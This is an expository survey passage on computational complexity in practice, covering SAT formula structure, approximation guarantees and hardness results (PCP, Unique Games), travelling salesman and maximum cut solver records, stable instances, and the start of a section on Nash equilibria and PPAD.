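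None of these parameters predicted solving time well. On application formulas, a statistical model that used only the numbers of variables and clauses accounted for 3% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time. Adding treewidth gave 5%, adding weak backdoors 4% and adding the CDCL version 14%, though each model covered a different subset of the formulas. The best combination listed reached 29%. Solving time was much more predictable for the program-testing formulas, but their size alone accounted for 84% of the variation.

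### Communities of variables

Engineers build circuits and programs from modules, and the formulas that describe them inherit this structure. In many industrial formulas, the variables fall into communities with many links inside them and few between them. *Modularity* measures this as the share of links that lie inside communities, minus the share expected if the links were random but each variable kept its number of links. With 20 equal communities and 95% of links inside them, modularity is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

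Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, found high modularity in most application formulas and no such structure in random ones. They also found that the clauses a CDCL solver learns gradually destroy the communities. Using the original communities to identify relevant learned clauses made several solvers faster, especially on satisfiable formulas.

A highly modular formula can still be hard. If one hundred unsatisfiable random formulas of equal size share no variables, their conjunction has a modularity of about 0.99, but refuting it is as hard as refuting the easiest of them. Mull and colleagues proved that some highly modular formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs.

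Li, Chung and colleagues, in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*, tried to exclude such cases by repeatedly splitting communities until no further split raised the modularity. Industrial formulas typically had small final communities and few links between communities. A classifier trained on these and related features identified which of five sources a formula came from with 99.6% accuracy. A second model accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time, far more than the models of Zulkoski and colleagues did on application formulas.

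That figure comes from 1,880 formulas, out of a collection of 10,869. Li and colleagues left out formulas that their solver finished almost immediately and those it couldn't finish in 5,000 seconds, so the model was tested only on moderately hard formulas. The model accounted for 94% of the variation in program-testing formulas, 74% in verification and only 48% in cryptography, where the solver had failed on 71% of the original formulas.

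### Parameters with theorems and parameters that predict

Li and colleagues call a parameter *rigorous* if small values provably make formulas easy or if it supports some other complexity bound. They call it *correlative* if it differs between industrial and other formulas and tracks solving time. In 2021 they wrote that no known parameter was both strongly rigorous and strongly correlative on a large share of industrial formulas. Theorems exist for treewidth and backdoors, but their measured values are often too large for the theorems to apply, or predict solving time poorly. Modularity separates industrial formulas from random ones, but some modular formulas are hard, so modularity alone can't guarantee that a formula is easy.

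A theorem has to hold for every formula with a small parameter, including contrived ones that may not appear in the collection where a correlation was found. Using a hierarchy of communities rules out some of these contrived formulas. If the final communities have at most about log n variables, or about 20 for a formula with a million variables, none of them can contain a large hard formula. Li and colleagues also proved that if the hierarchy is shallow and has few enough links between communities at every level, the formula contains no large *expander*, a network in which every group of up to half the points has many links to the rest. Most proofs that a formula has no short resolution proof rely on expanders.

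This rules out the usual way of proving such formulas hard, but they may still be hard. Li and colleagues had no upper bound on CDCL's running time in terms of these parameters, and they constructed hard formulas that meet some but not all of the conditions. The 2026 results of Molter and Lampis describe more precisely how large treewidth increases running time, but they help explain solvers' success only on instances with small treewidth.

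## Approximation guarantees and the limits proved on them

When finding the best solution would take too long, a slightly worse one may be acceptable. An *approximation algorithm* runs in polynomial time and has a proven limit on how far its answers can be from the optimum. Its *approximation ratio* is the worst ratio, over all instances, between the value it finds and the optimal value. A travelling salesman algorithm with ratio 3/2 never returns a trip more than 50% longer than the shortest. If larger values are better, the ratio is usually written as a number below 1, so an algorithm with ratio 0.9 always achieves at least 90% of the maximum.

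### From knapsack to clique

NP-complete problems all reduce to each other, but a reduction need not turn near-optimal solutions of one problem into near-optimal solutions of another. The best possible approximation ratios therefore differ widely from problem to problem.

For the knapsack problem, polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the optimum as desired. Suppose there are n items, each light enough to pack alone, and the largest profit is p. The algorithm rounds every profit down to a multiple of εp/n. This loses at most εp in total, and the optimum is at least p, so the loss is at most a fraction ε of the optimum. In units of εp/n, the rounded profits are whole numbers no larger than n/ε. The algorithm then finds the lightest set for every possible total profit in about n³/ε steps. For 100 items and a 1% error, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps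 per second.

The *set cover* problem is to choose the fewest sets that together contain all n items, such as the fewest radio masts that reach n villages. A greedy program repeatedly picks the mast that reaches the most villages still without a signal. If k masts are enough, one of them must reach at least 1/k of the remaining villages, so each greedy pick does too. After t picks, fewer than n·e^(−t/k) villages remain, so none remain once t reaches k ln n. The greedy program therefore uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of masts, or seven times for 1,000 villages. In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that guaranteeing a solution within (1 − ε) ln n times the minimum is NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0. Uriel Feige had ruled out such a guarantee in 1998, but only on the stronger assumption that no algorithm solves every NP problem in n^O(log log n) steps, slightly more than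 polynomial.

Finding the largest clique is at the other extreme. A program that returns a single point is already within a factor of n, and the limit of n^(1−ε) mentioned earlier rules out almost any better guarantee.

### Travelling salesman with different distances

The best achievable ratio can also differ between versions of the same problem. If distances can be any positive numbers, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant ratio for travelling salesman unless P = NP. To rule out a ratio of 1,000, for example, take the earlier translation of the road problem, in which towns with a direct road are at distance 1, and set all other distances to 1,000n instead of 2. A round trip that uses only roads has length n, and any other round trip is longer than 1,000n. An algorithm with ratio 1,000 could therefore decide whether a round trip by road exists, which is NP-hard.

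These distances break the *triangle inequality*, the condition that going directly is never longer than going through a third place. If it holds, an algorithm that Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov found independently in 1976 has ratio 3/2:

1. Connect the cities by a tree of the smallest total length. Removing one link from the best round trip leaves a tree, so the smallest tree is no longer than the best trip.
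2. Find the cities where an odd number of tree links meet, and join them in pairs as cheaply as possible. A round trip through only these cities, in the order of the best trip, is no longer than the best trip. Its alternate links form two possible pairings, so the cheaper one costs at most half as much as the best trip.
3. Every city now has an even number of links, so a driver can follow each link once and return to the start. Skipping cities already visited makes the trip no longer.

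According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), some people thought the approximation ratio of 3/2 was optimal and tried to prove it. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the ratio by 10⁻³⁶, which showed that 3/2 is not the limit. Klein guesses that the true limit is 4/3.

Stronger conditions on the distances allow better guarantees:

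| Distances | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|
| Any positive numbers | no constant, unless P = NP |
| Triangle inequality | just under 3/2 |
| Number of links on the shortest route through a network | 89/64 ≈ 1.39 |
| Every distance 1 or 2 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| No direct leg longer than 60% of any detour | 1.1 |
| Straight lines in the plane | any number above 1 |

*Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowers the ratio for such networks from 7/5 to 89/64, the first improvement in 14 years.

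Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026) proved the ratio of 1.1 in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*. Their condition can hold when a driver also spends time at each stop. If all stops take the same time, the 60% condition is guaranteed to hold when each stop takes at least twice as long as the longest drive. The ratio then applies to the total time, including stops.

### Maximum cut on a ring of five points

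In the *maximum cut* problem, the task is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random split cuts half of the links on average, which is at least half of the maximum. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised this guarantee to about 0.878 of the maximum.

If five points form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, then splitting them into two groups can cut at most four of the five links. A walk around the ring ends where it began, so it must change groups an even number of times and can't do so on all five links.

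Each point i has a number xᵢ, which is 1 if the point is in one group and −1 if it is in the other. The number of cut links is the sum of (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 over all links, because this term is 1 if the link between i and j is cut and 0 if it isn't. Maximizing this sum is NP-hard in general. Goemans and Williamson replaced each number with an arrow of length 1, which can point in any direction in n-dimensional space. They replaced xᵢxⱼ with the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows, so each link contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the sum.

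This easier version is a *relaxation*. It still allows every ordinary split, with all arrows along one line, so its maximum is at least the size of the best cut. It is also a *semidefinite program*, a generalization of a linear program, and algorithms can solve it to any precision in polynomial time.

For the ring, the best arrows lie in a plane, with the arrows of neighbouring points 144 degrees apart. Each link contributes about 0.905, for a total of 4.52. No cut can exceed this total, and the size of a cut is a whole number, so no cut has more than four links.

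To turn the arrows back into groups, the algorithm draws a random line through their common starting point and puts the arrows on each side into one group. In higher dimensions, a random *hyperplane* replaces the line. The chance of separating two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, here 144/180 = 0.8. The average cut is therefore 5 × 0.8 = 4. No cut is larger than 4, so the average can be 4 only if the algorithm finds an optimal cut every time.

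The guarantee for all networks comes from comparing these two quantities for a single link:

| Angle between arrows | Value in the relaxation | Chance of being cut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.878 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With θ in radians, the ratio of a link's chance of being cut to its value in the relaxation is 2θ / (π(1 − cos θ)). This ratio is smallest where tan(θ/2) = θ, at about 2.331 radians (133.6 degrees), where it is just over 0.878. Adding this bound over all links gives an average cut of at least 0.878 times the relaxation's total, which is itself at least the maximum cut.

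### The PCP theorem

Proving that a ratio can't be improved requires a reduction that produces a *gap*, as the road example did. Cook's reduction to SAT doesn't produce one, because even when the original answer is "no", some assignment may satisfy all but one of the clauses, for example by describing a computation with a single wrong step. An algorithm that satisfies 99% of clauses therefore can't distinguish a "no" from a "yes".

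The *PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem*, proved in the early 1990s, supplies the gap needed to prove limits on approximation. It states that certificates for every NP problem can be written so that a checker can test them by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is. The checker always accepts a correct certificate. If the answer is "no", it rejects every supposed certificate with probability at least one half. These certificates use error-correcting codes, which spread the effect of a single mistake over a large share of the bits.

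The checker can be turned into a constraint problem with a gap between the "yes" and "no" cases. The variables are the bits of the certificate, and there is one constraint for each set of random choices the checker could make, so there are only polynomially many constraints. If the answer is "yes", some assignment satisfies all of them. If it is "no", no assignment satisfies more than half. A polynomial-time algorithm that always satisfied more than half of the maximum possible number would tell the two cases apart, so one exists only if P = NP.

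### Håstad's threshold for 3-SAT

In a 3-SAT formula whose clauses each have three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A program can match this without randomness by fixing one variable at a time, always choosing a value that doesn't lower the average. In the late 1990s Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed ratio above 7/8 is NP-hard.

In XOR-SAT with three variables per equation, each equation says whether the sum of its variables is odd or even. If some assignment satisfies every equation, finding one is easy. But Håstad showed that, for every fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which none satisfies more than 1/2 + ε. So even when 99% of the equations can be satisfied at once, it is NP-hard to satisfy noticeably more than the half that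 random guessing satisfies on average.

Four clauses can express one equation. For "x + y + z is odd", they are:

(x or y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

If the equation holds, all four clauses hold, and otherwise exactly one fails. So when almost all the equations can hold together, almost all the clauses can too. When about half the equations must fail, about one clause in eight must fail, so at most about 7/8 of the clauses can hold. Håstad also proved the harder result that 7/8 remains the limit even for satisfiable formulas.

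Translating the equations into other problems can shrink the gap. Liu and colleagues turn them into travelling salesman maps on which every distance is 1 or 2. Pieces of the map represent variables, and the two standard ways of travelling through a piece stand for 0 and 1. Each failed equation adds links of length 2 to the trip. But the construction needs many cities per equation, so even when half the equations fail, the trip is only slightly longer. They prove that guaranteeing a ratio below 2639/2634, or 0.19% above the optimum, is NP-hard. The best known algorithm guarantees a trip at most 14.3% above the optimum, and the true limit could be anywhere in between.

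### The Unique Games Conjecture

Maximum cut also had a gap, between ratios of 0.878 and 0.941, because approximating it was known to be NP-hard only for ratios above 16/17 (about 0.941). In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that, if true, would close this gap and many others.

A *unique game* is a network in which every point must receive one of r labels. Each link has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. For example, suppose points a, b and c take labels from 0 to 4, and the rules are b = a + 1, c = b + 1 and a = c + 1, all modulo 5. Together these rules would require a = a + 3, which is impossible modulo 5, so at most two of them can hold. Maximum cut is a unique game with two labels, where every rule requires the ends of a link to differ.

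If all the rules can hold together, the game is easy, because choosing a label for one point determines the labels of all the points connected to it. With r labels, a program needs to try at most r choices for each connected part. Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture* states that the game becomes hard once a few rules must fail. Specifically, for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels r for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold from games where at most a fraction ε can. With ε = 0.01, this means distinguishing games where 99% of the rules can hold from games where at most 1% can.

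In 2007 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell proved that, if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the exact limit for maximum cut. They replaced each point of a unique game with a cube of 2ʳ points, one for every string of r bits. The links mostly join strings that differ in about 84.5% of their bits. Splitting a cube according to a single bit therefore cuts about 84.5% of the links, and that bit's position can represent a label. A split that doesn't depend noticeably on any one bit can cut at most about 74.2%. A split that cuts more must therefore depend noticeably on some bits, whose positions give good labels for the original game. The ratio of 74.2 to 84.5 is 0.878, and both percentages appear in the table above at the worst angle.

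A year later Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, where each constraint involves a fixed number of variables and each variable has a fixed number of possible values. If the conjecture holds, a natural semidefinite relaxation followed by a suitable form of rounding is optimal for all of these problems, as Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) summarize the theorem in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*. For 3-SAT, however, even the optimal method can't beat random assignment.

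### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by an internal model, of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games with the required gap. The strongest earlier result of this kind applied only when about half of the constraints, rather than nearly all, could be satisfied in the good case.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) identifies the main new idea as a way to encode labels. The construction represents each label by many bit strings and reads it back with a nonlinear rule. It then adds random noise that rarely changes the label but disrupts strategies that depend on too many independent combinations of bits. An existing theorem handles the simpler strategies that remain. The number of labels and the exponent in the reduction's running time grow like a tower of exponentials as the permitted error shrinks, so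 the proof, like the refutation of ETH, concerns growth rates and not problems of ordinary size.

The unique games proof has a Lean certificate. A certificate shows only that the statement written in Lean is true, so someone must check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xie notes that the unique games code covers the full statement and also includes proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem on equations.

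The paper is very hard to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the conjecture for years, found it impossible to read without AI help (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Fortnow has since had Claude write a clearer version (Computational Complexity, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers from the same release because of a misplaced minus sign, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that those were in algebraic geometry.

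The limits for particular problems do not depend on this proof alone, because *OpenAI Math Collection* also contains direct proofs for maximum cut and vertex cover that start from older PCP results. For vertex cover, a simple method has ratio 2. It picks any uncovered link, adds both ends, and repeats. The best cover must contain at least one end of each link picked, so the method uses at most twice as many points as necessary. The new proof shows that no fixed ratio below 2 is possible in polynomial time unless P = NP. The previous limit was √2 (about 1.414).

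In September, Yumou Fei, Dor Minzer and Shuo Wang had published a human proof of a related conjecture by Khot. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), they hurried to release it after hearing rumours of OpenAI's result. In a *4-to-1 game*, a label at one end of a link still determines the label at the other, but every four labels lead to the same one. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where all the rules can hold from games where at most a fraction ε can. Unique games can't have this property, because they are easy to solve when all the rules can hold.

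Having all the rules hold matters for colouring problems. Suppose a network can be coloured with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Fei and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to find such a colouring with any fixed number of colours, even a million. Earlier proofs covered only up to five colours. The best known algorithm uses slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours for n points.

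### What these theorems rule out

The maximum cut theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 88% of the maximum on every network. As with other worst-case results, the networks on which an algorithm falls short may be rare. Neither a program that reached 99% on every circuit a company designs nor an optimal cut of the five-point ring would contradict the theorem.

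The limit can also rise if we consider only networks in which every point has at most d links. For these, Buhai and colleagues improved the guarantee to 0.878 plus an amount of order 1/(d log d). Their algorithm shifts the random dividing line slightly for each point, depending on where its neighbours are likely to end up. They also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a larger improvement. Raghavendra had conjectured that a gain of order 1/√d was possible, which is much larger when d is large.

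A guarantee is also of limited use for predicting typical performance. A ratio of 3/2 doesn't mean that trips will typically be 50% too long, and an algorithm with a worse ratio may find shorter trips on the maps people use, so the quality of solutions on those maps has to be measured. For a single instance, a relaxation can sometimes provide a much stronger guarantee than the general theorem. The total of 4.52, for example, proved that a cut of four was optimal.

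## How close optimizers come on typical instances

For travelling salesman instances that obey the triangle inequality, the best proven guarantee still allows a tour almost 50% longer than the shortest one. Solvers do much better on real maps, and they can often prove how close their tours are to the shortest.

### Travelling salesman records

The largest map in TSPLIB, a standard collection of test problems, has 85,900 points and comes from a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, describe a proof that its shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long. The solver, Concorde, needed more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* reports an optimal tour through even more points, 119,614 stars. For the largest maps, solvers give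 a tour and a limit on how far it can be from the optimum:

| Map | Points | Proven distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean bars, by road | 81,998 | optimal |
| Chip design | 85,900 | optimal |
| Stars | 119,614 | optimal |
| Towns and villages of the world | 1,904,711 | at most 0.047% |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | at most 0.00074% |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | at most 0.38% |

According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best known world tour is 7,515,756 km long. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025, beating the previous record by 44 metres. A lower bound from 2007 shows that every tour is at least 7,512,218 km long, which leaves a gap of 3,538 km. The record has fallen by only 22 km since October 2011, so most of the gap is probably due to the old bound rather than the tour.

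Finding a good tour is usually much quicker than proving that it is good. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun's search program, LKH, took an hour to come within 0.09% of the shortest tour of Korean bars and found the shortest tour the next day. Proving that tour was the shortest took another two months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time.

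### Proving a bound for one instance

Like the maximum cut algorithm, these proofs use relaxations, but theirs are linear programs. As a small example, suppose villages A, B and C lie on one bank of a river, opposite D, E and F respectively. Each village is 1 km by road from the one opposite, 2 km from the other two on its own bank, and 3 km from the remaining two.

The linear program gives each link a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link. It minimizes the total length subject to two rules that every tour obeys:

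- The values of the links at each village add up to 2.
- If we divide the villages into two groups, the links between the groups add up to at least 2.

Fractions are allowed, so the solution need not be a tour. Here the best solution gives a value of 1 to each of the three river crossings and 1/2 to each of the six links along the banks, for a total of 9 km. No tour can be shorter than 9 km. The tour A–B–C–F–E–D–A is 10 km long, so it is at most about 11% longer than the shortest tour.

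*Branch and bound* can close this gap. It splits the tours into those that use the link between A and B and those that don't. Solving the linear program again with that link's value fixed at 1 gives a lower bound of 10 km, and so does solving it with the value fixed at 0. Every tour belongs to one of these cases, so the 10 km tour is optimal. If either bound had still been 9 km, the solver would have split that case again.

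Large maps also need *cutting planes*, extra rules that all tours satisfy but some fractional solutions violate. With 18,312 of these rules, the linear program for the 85,900-point map gave a bound only 963 units below the length of the best tour. This small gap ruled out all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion possible links, because using any of the others would have made the tour too long. Branching completed the proof, which Applegate and colleagues stored in a 32-megabyte file. A separate program checked it in 569 hours without using a linear-programming solver.

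The resulting guarantee covers only one map, but it requires no assumptions about where the map came from. A delivery planner can stop the solver at any time and know the most a better route could save.

However, the bound may be poor, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. A map of 49,603 historic sites in the United States required 830,505 cases, while the larger Korean map required only 2,121. The team had spent more time on cutting planes and on choosing each split for the Korean map, but could not rule out that luck also helped.

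### Maximum cut, set cover and integer programs

The October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing more than about 87.8% of the maximum cut on every network is NP-hard. In *Maximum Cuts and Fractional Cut Covers* (2026), Benedetto Proença, Carli Silva and colleagues ran the Goemans–Williamson method on 32 test networks and kept the best of roughly 600 to 1,400 random splits for each. The method's relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum cut, which shows that the best split achieved at least 94% of the maximum on all 16 dense networks and at least 99% on nine of them. The lowest such guarantee for the 16 sparse networks was 92.6%.

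The cuts may be better than these figures suggest, because the relaxation can overestimate the maximum. On the ring of five points, the largest cut has 4 edges but the relaxation gives a bound of 4.52, so it guarantees only that an optimal cut is within 88% of the maximum. Branch and bound can sometimes find the true maximum in such cases. Rehfeldt, Koch and Shinano (2022), in *Faster exact solution of sparse MaxCut and QUBO problems*, used it to solve several standard test instances for the first time.

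Independent set has almost no useful worst-case guarantee, yet solvers find the optimum on many small networks. *Branch-and-Cut for Maximum $k$-Independent Sets with Spectral Bounds* (2026) considers a version in which the chosen points must be more than k links apart. The paper reports that its solver found optimal solutions for 414 of 416 test cases with up to 256 points, but for only 56 of 128 larger ones.

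For set cover, the limit on guarantees is about ln n times the minimum, or 6.2 times for 507 items. The railway problem fast0507 is to find the cheapest set of crew schedules that covers 507 trips, from about 63,000 possible schedules. Wizwand's *Mixed Integer Linear Programming on MIPLIB fast0507*, an automatically compiled list of results, reports that the commercial solver Gurobi reached the optimal cost of 174 in 29 seconds. One much-studied instance doesn't show how solvers do on set cover in general.

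Gurobi solves *mixed-integer programs*, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Many scheduling and routing problems can be written this way. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that better software alone made such solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. If so, an instance that the 2015 software solved in one second would have taken the 1991 software nine days on the same computer.

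Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that software became about 50 times faster over that period and hardware about 20 times, for a combined speedup of about 1,000. The gains varied widely between instances. They think 50 is a considerable underestimate, because new solvers take only seconds on many instances that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

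### Where hard instances come from

Hardness proofs build their instances from special pieces, such as the parts of a travelling salesman map that stand for variables. Bilu and Linial point out in *Are stable instances easy?* (2009) that a reduction from SAT to clustering may produce only "clearly artificial" instances that nobody needs to solve.

Some problems may be easy only on instances with special structure, and unique games are an example. In 2008 Sanjeev Arora, Subhash Khot and colleagues proved that these games are easy on expanders, graphs in which no part is weakly connected to the rest. If the share of rules that must fail is small enough compared with the expansion, their algorithm satisfies most of the rules in polynomial time. The few failing rules can't separate a large region from the rest of an expander, so a semidefinite relaxation keeps the labels of distant points consistent,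 and choosing a label for one point indicates good labels for most others.

Random networks in which every point has the same number of links, at least three, are almost always expanders. Unique games on expanders are easy, so hard ones need networks with weakly connected parts. But many real networks have such parts, so this result doesn't show that practical instances are easy. Random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold are also hard for solvers, even though they contain no special pieces.

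### Stable optima

Bilu and Linial suggested that an instance matters in practice only if small errors in the data don't change its best solution. They call a maximum cut instance *γ-stable* if the same cut remains the only best one whenever each link's weight is multiplied by its own factor between 1 and γ. Other researchers call this *perturbation resilience*.

Suppose we want to sort three voice recordings by speaker, and their pairwise differences are 5, 4 and 1. The maximum cut separates the two most similar recordings from the third and has weight 9. If we multiply the smallest difference by 4, another cut also reaches 9. The instance is therefore γ-stable for every γ below 4.

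Bilu and Linial's first algorithm solves every instance with γ above √(Δn), where n is the number of points and Δ is the largest number of links at any point. It starts with each point as a separate piece and repeatedly joins the smallest piece to another:

1. There are two ways to join a pair of pieces, depending on which sides of the cut go together. Each way cuts a different bundle of links between them. The algorithm chooses the heaviest bundle available.
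2. Suppose this choice is wrong. Swapping the two sides of the small piece in the best cut would then gain the chosen bundle and lose at most one bundle for each neighbouring piece, none of them heavier.
3. If the piece has k points, it has at most kΔ neighbouring pieces. Since it is the smallest, there are also at most n/k pieces in all. The smaller of these two numbers is at most √(Δn), so the loss is at most √(Δn) times the gain.
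4. In a γ-stable instance, the loss must be more than γ times the gain. With γ above √(Δn), the choice can't have been wrong.

For 100 points that are all linked to each other, γ must exceed 99, so the best cut would have to remain the best even if the data contained errors of up to a factor of 99. Roughgarden reports that later work reduced the requirement to the order of √(log n) · log log n, which is about 10 for a million points if the hidden constant is 1. There is also evidence that much smaller values of γ are not enough for a polynomial-time algorithm.

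A factor of 2 is enough for several kinds of clustering. When the groups form around centres, this condition implies that every point is more than twice as far from any other centre as from its own. One customer who lives 4 km from their own warehouse and 7 km from another would violate it.

In 2009, Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Anupam Gupta proposed a different condition, *approximation stability*. It requires every grouping whose objective value is within a factor c of the minimum to agree with the correct grouping on all but a fraction ε of the points. Under this condition, their algorithm finds a nearly correct grouping for some clustering problems, even when approximating the minimum within a factor c is NP-hard in general.

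This condition also means that the groups must be far apart. Suppose 1,000 points lie at an average distance of 1 from their centres, so the total cost is 1,000, and let c = 1.1 and ε = 1%. If 11 points were each at most 9 units farther from a second centre than from their own, moving them to it would add at most 99 to the cost. The new grouping would be within 10% of the minimum but wrong on more than 1% of the points, which the condition forbids. So for at least 990 of the points, the second-nearest centre must be farther away than the nearest by more than nine times the average distance.

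Raising ε to 10% reduces this separation to about one average distance. But the bound on the algorithm's error is proportional to ε/(c − 1), which then equals 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Shai Ben-David argued in 2015 that such theorems generally assume much clearer groups than realistic data have. The theorems show that very clear groups are easy to find, but solvers also succeed on data without them.

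### Problems on which solvers do badly

Exact solvers do far worse on the *quadratic assignment* problem, which is to place n departments in n rooms so as to minimize the traffic between each pair of departments times the distance between their rooms, summed over all pairs. Travelling salesman is the special case in which the traffic forms a ring. In 2000 Kurt Anstreicher and colleagues first solved a standard instance with 30 departments, using an average of about 650 computers for a week. Heuristics had found the best arrangement years earlier, so the computers were needed only to prove it optimal. How much each placement adds to the total depends on all the others, so the lower bounds are weak until the solver has fixed many placements.

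Heuristics can fail too. *Quadratic unconstrained binary optimization benchmark problems from mixed Hamming packings* (2026) builds instances from the problem of choosing as many code words as possible so that any two differ in at least a set number of positions. On the hardest instances, many standard heuristics missed the best solution, but an exact solver found it after the problems were rewritten as mixed-integer programs.

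For some mixed-integer programs, finding any solution that satisfies all the constraints is difficult. ZIB (2026), a research institute in Berlin, reports that its winning software in that year's Land-Doig competition found such a solution for 47 of 50 test instances. Gurobi with default settings found one for 44.

### Learned and AI-designed methods

Learned solvers for the travelling salesman problem have generally not matched the best classical ones. Wizwand's *Traveling Salesman Problem on TSP-10k* lists results up to February 2026 for maps of 10,000 cities. The best learned method, CADO, produced tours 2.68% longer than those of the classical solver LKH, even after its tours were improved with 2-opt. On a map with 1,304 cities, the classical solver Concorde found the optimal tour in 26 seconds, according to Wizwand's *Traveling Salesperson Problem on TSPLIB rl1304*. The learned method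 ViTSP came within 0.14% of the optimum in 27 seconds, while EoH, which uses heuristics written by a language model, produced a tour 90% longer than the optimum. Both lists predate the strongest current AI models.

Vehicle routing, in which several vehicles share the customers, shows a similar pattern. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) lists hundreds of improved solutions from 4 to 25 November, but only one entry, with six improvements, describes its method as AI-assisted. Many of the other entries describe methods that remove customers from neighbouring routes and reinsert them, then combine the best routes found so far. Some entries don't describe their method, and people may have used AI to write any of these programs. On one instance with seven vehicles, the best known distance fell by 1% in those three weeks, so these records are probably further from the optimum than the world tour is.

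AI can also improve a classical solver from within, as it has done for SAT. *MILP-Evo* (2026) automatically designs rules for choosing cutting planes and splits in mixed-integer programs. Its gains were clearest on independent set problems, and its results elsewhere were uneven. A bad rule makes the solver slower but doesn't invalidate its lower bounds, so the user still gets a guarantee.

Comparisons on public test problems are becoming less reliable. Mittelmann warns in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* that developers can use machine learning to tune a solver to a benchmark whose instances they know.

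## Equilibria that can be computed: approximate, correlated and no-regret

Routing and scheduling problems usually have a single objective, but in a game each player has a different one, and each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player would want to change only their own. The best-known kind, the Nash equilibrium, is probably intractable in the worst case, but efficient algorithms exist for several weaker kinds, and simple learning rules lead to some of them.

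### Nash equilibrium and PPAD

Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads at the same moment, and each can stop or go. These are their payoffs, with the first driver's payoff listed first:

| | Second driver stops | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First driver goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. The crossroads game has three. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops. In the third, each driver tosses a coin to decide. Against someone who stops half the time, stopping earns an average of (4 + 1)/2 and going earns (5 + 0)/2. Both equal 2.5, so neither driver can gain by switching, but the two drivers crash a quarter of the time.

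John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomize. One version of the proof uses a continuous function that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would give a higher payoff. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this function leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged, and no player can do better than in that combination by changing strategy alone. But the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

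Because every game has an equilibrium, finding one is unlikely to be NP-hard. As with the lattice problems, NP-hardness would give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate, in this case an equilibrium of some game. Finding an equilibrium with special properties can still be NP-hard, and *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) mentions the example of maximizing the players' total payoff.

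The class *PPAD* contains search problems that always have a solution, for a reason that its standard problem, End-of-a-Line, illustrates. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) defines this problem. The input is two circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Given a point's label, one circuit computes the next point and the other computes the previous one, so the points form lines and loops. The point labelled with all zeros starts a line, and the task is to find any other end of a line. One must exist because a line through finitely many points has to stop somewhere. But with 100-bit labels, the line could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ points, too many to follow one by one.

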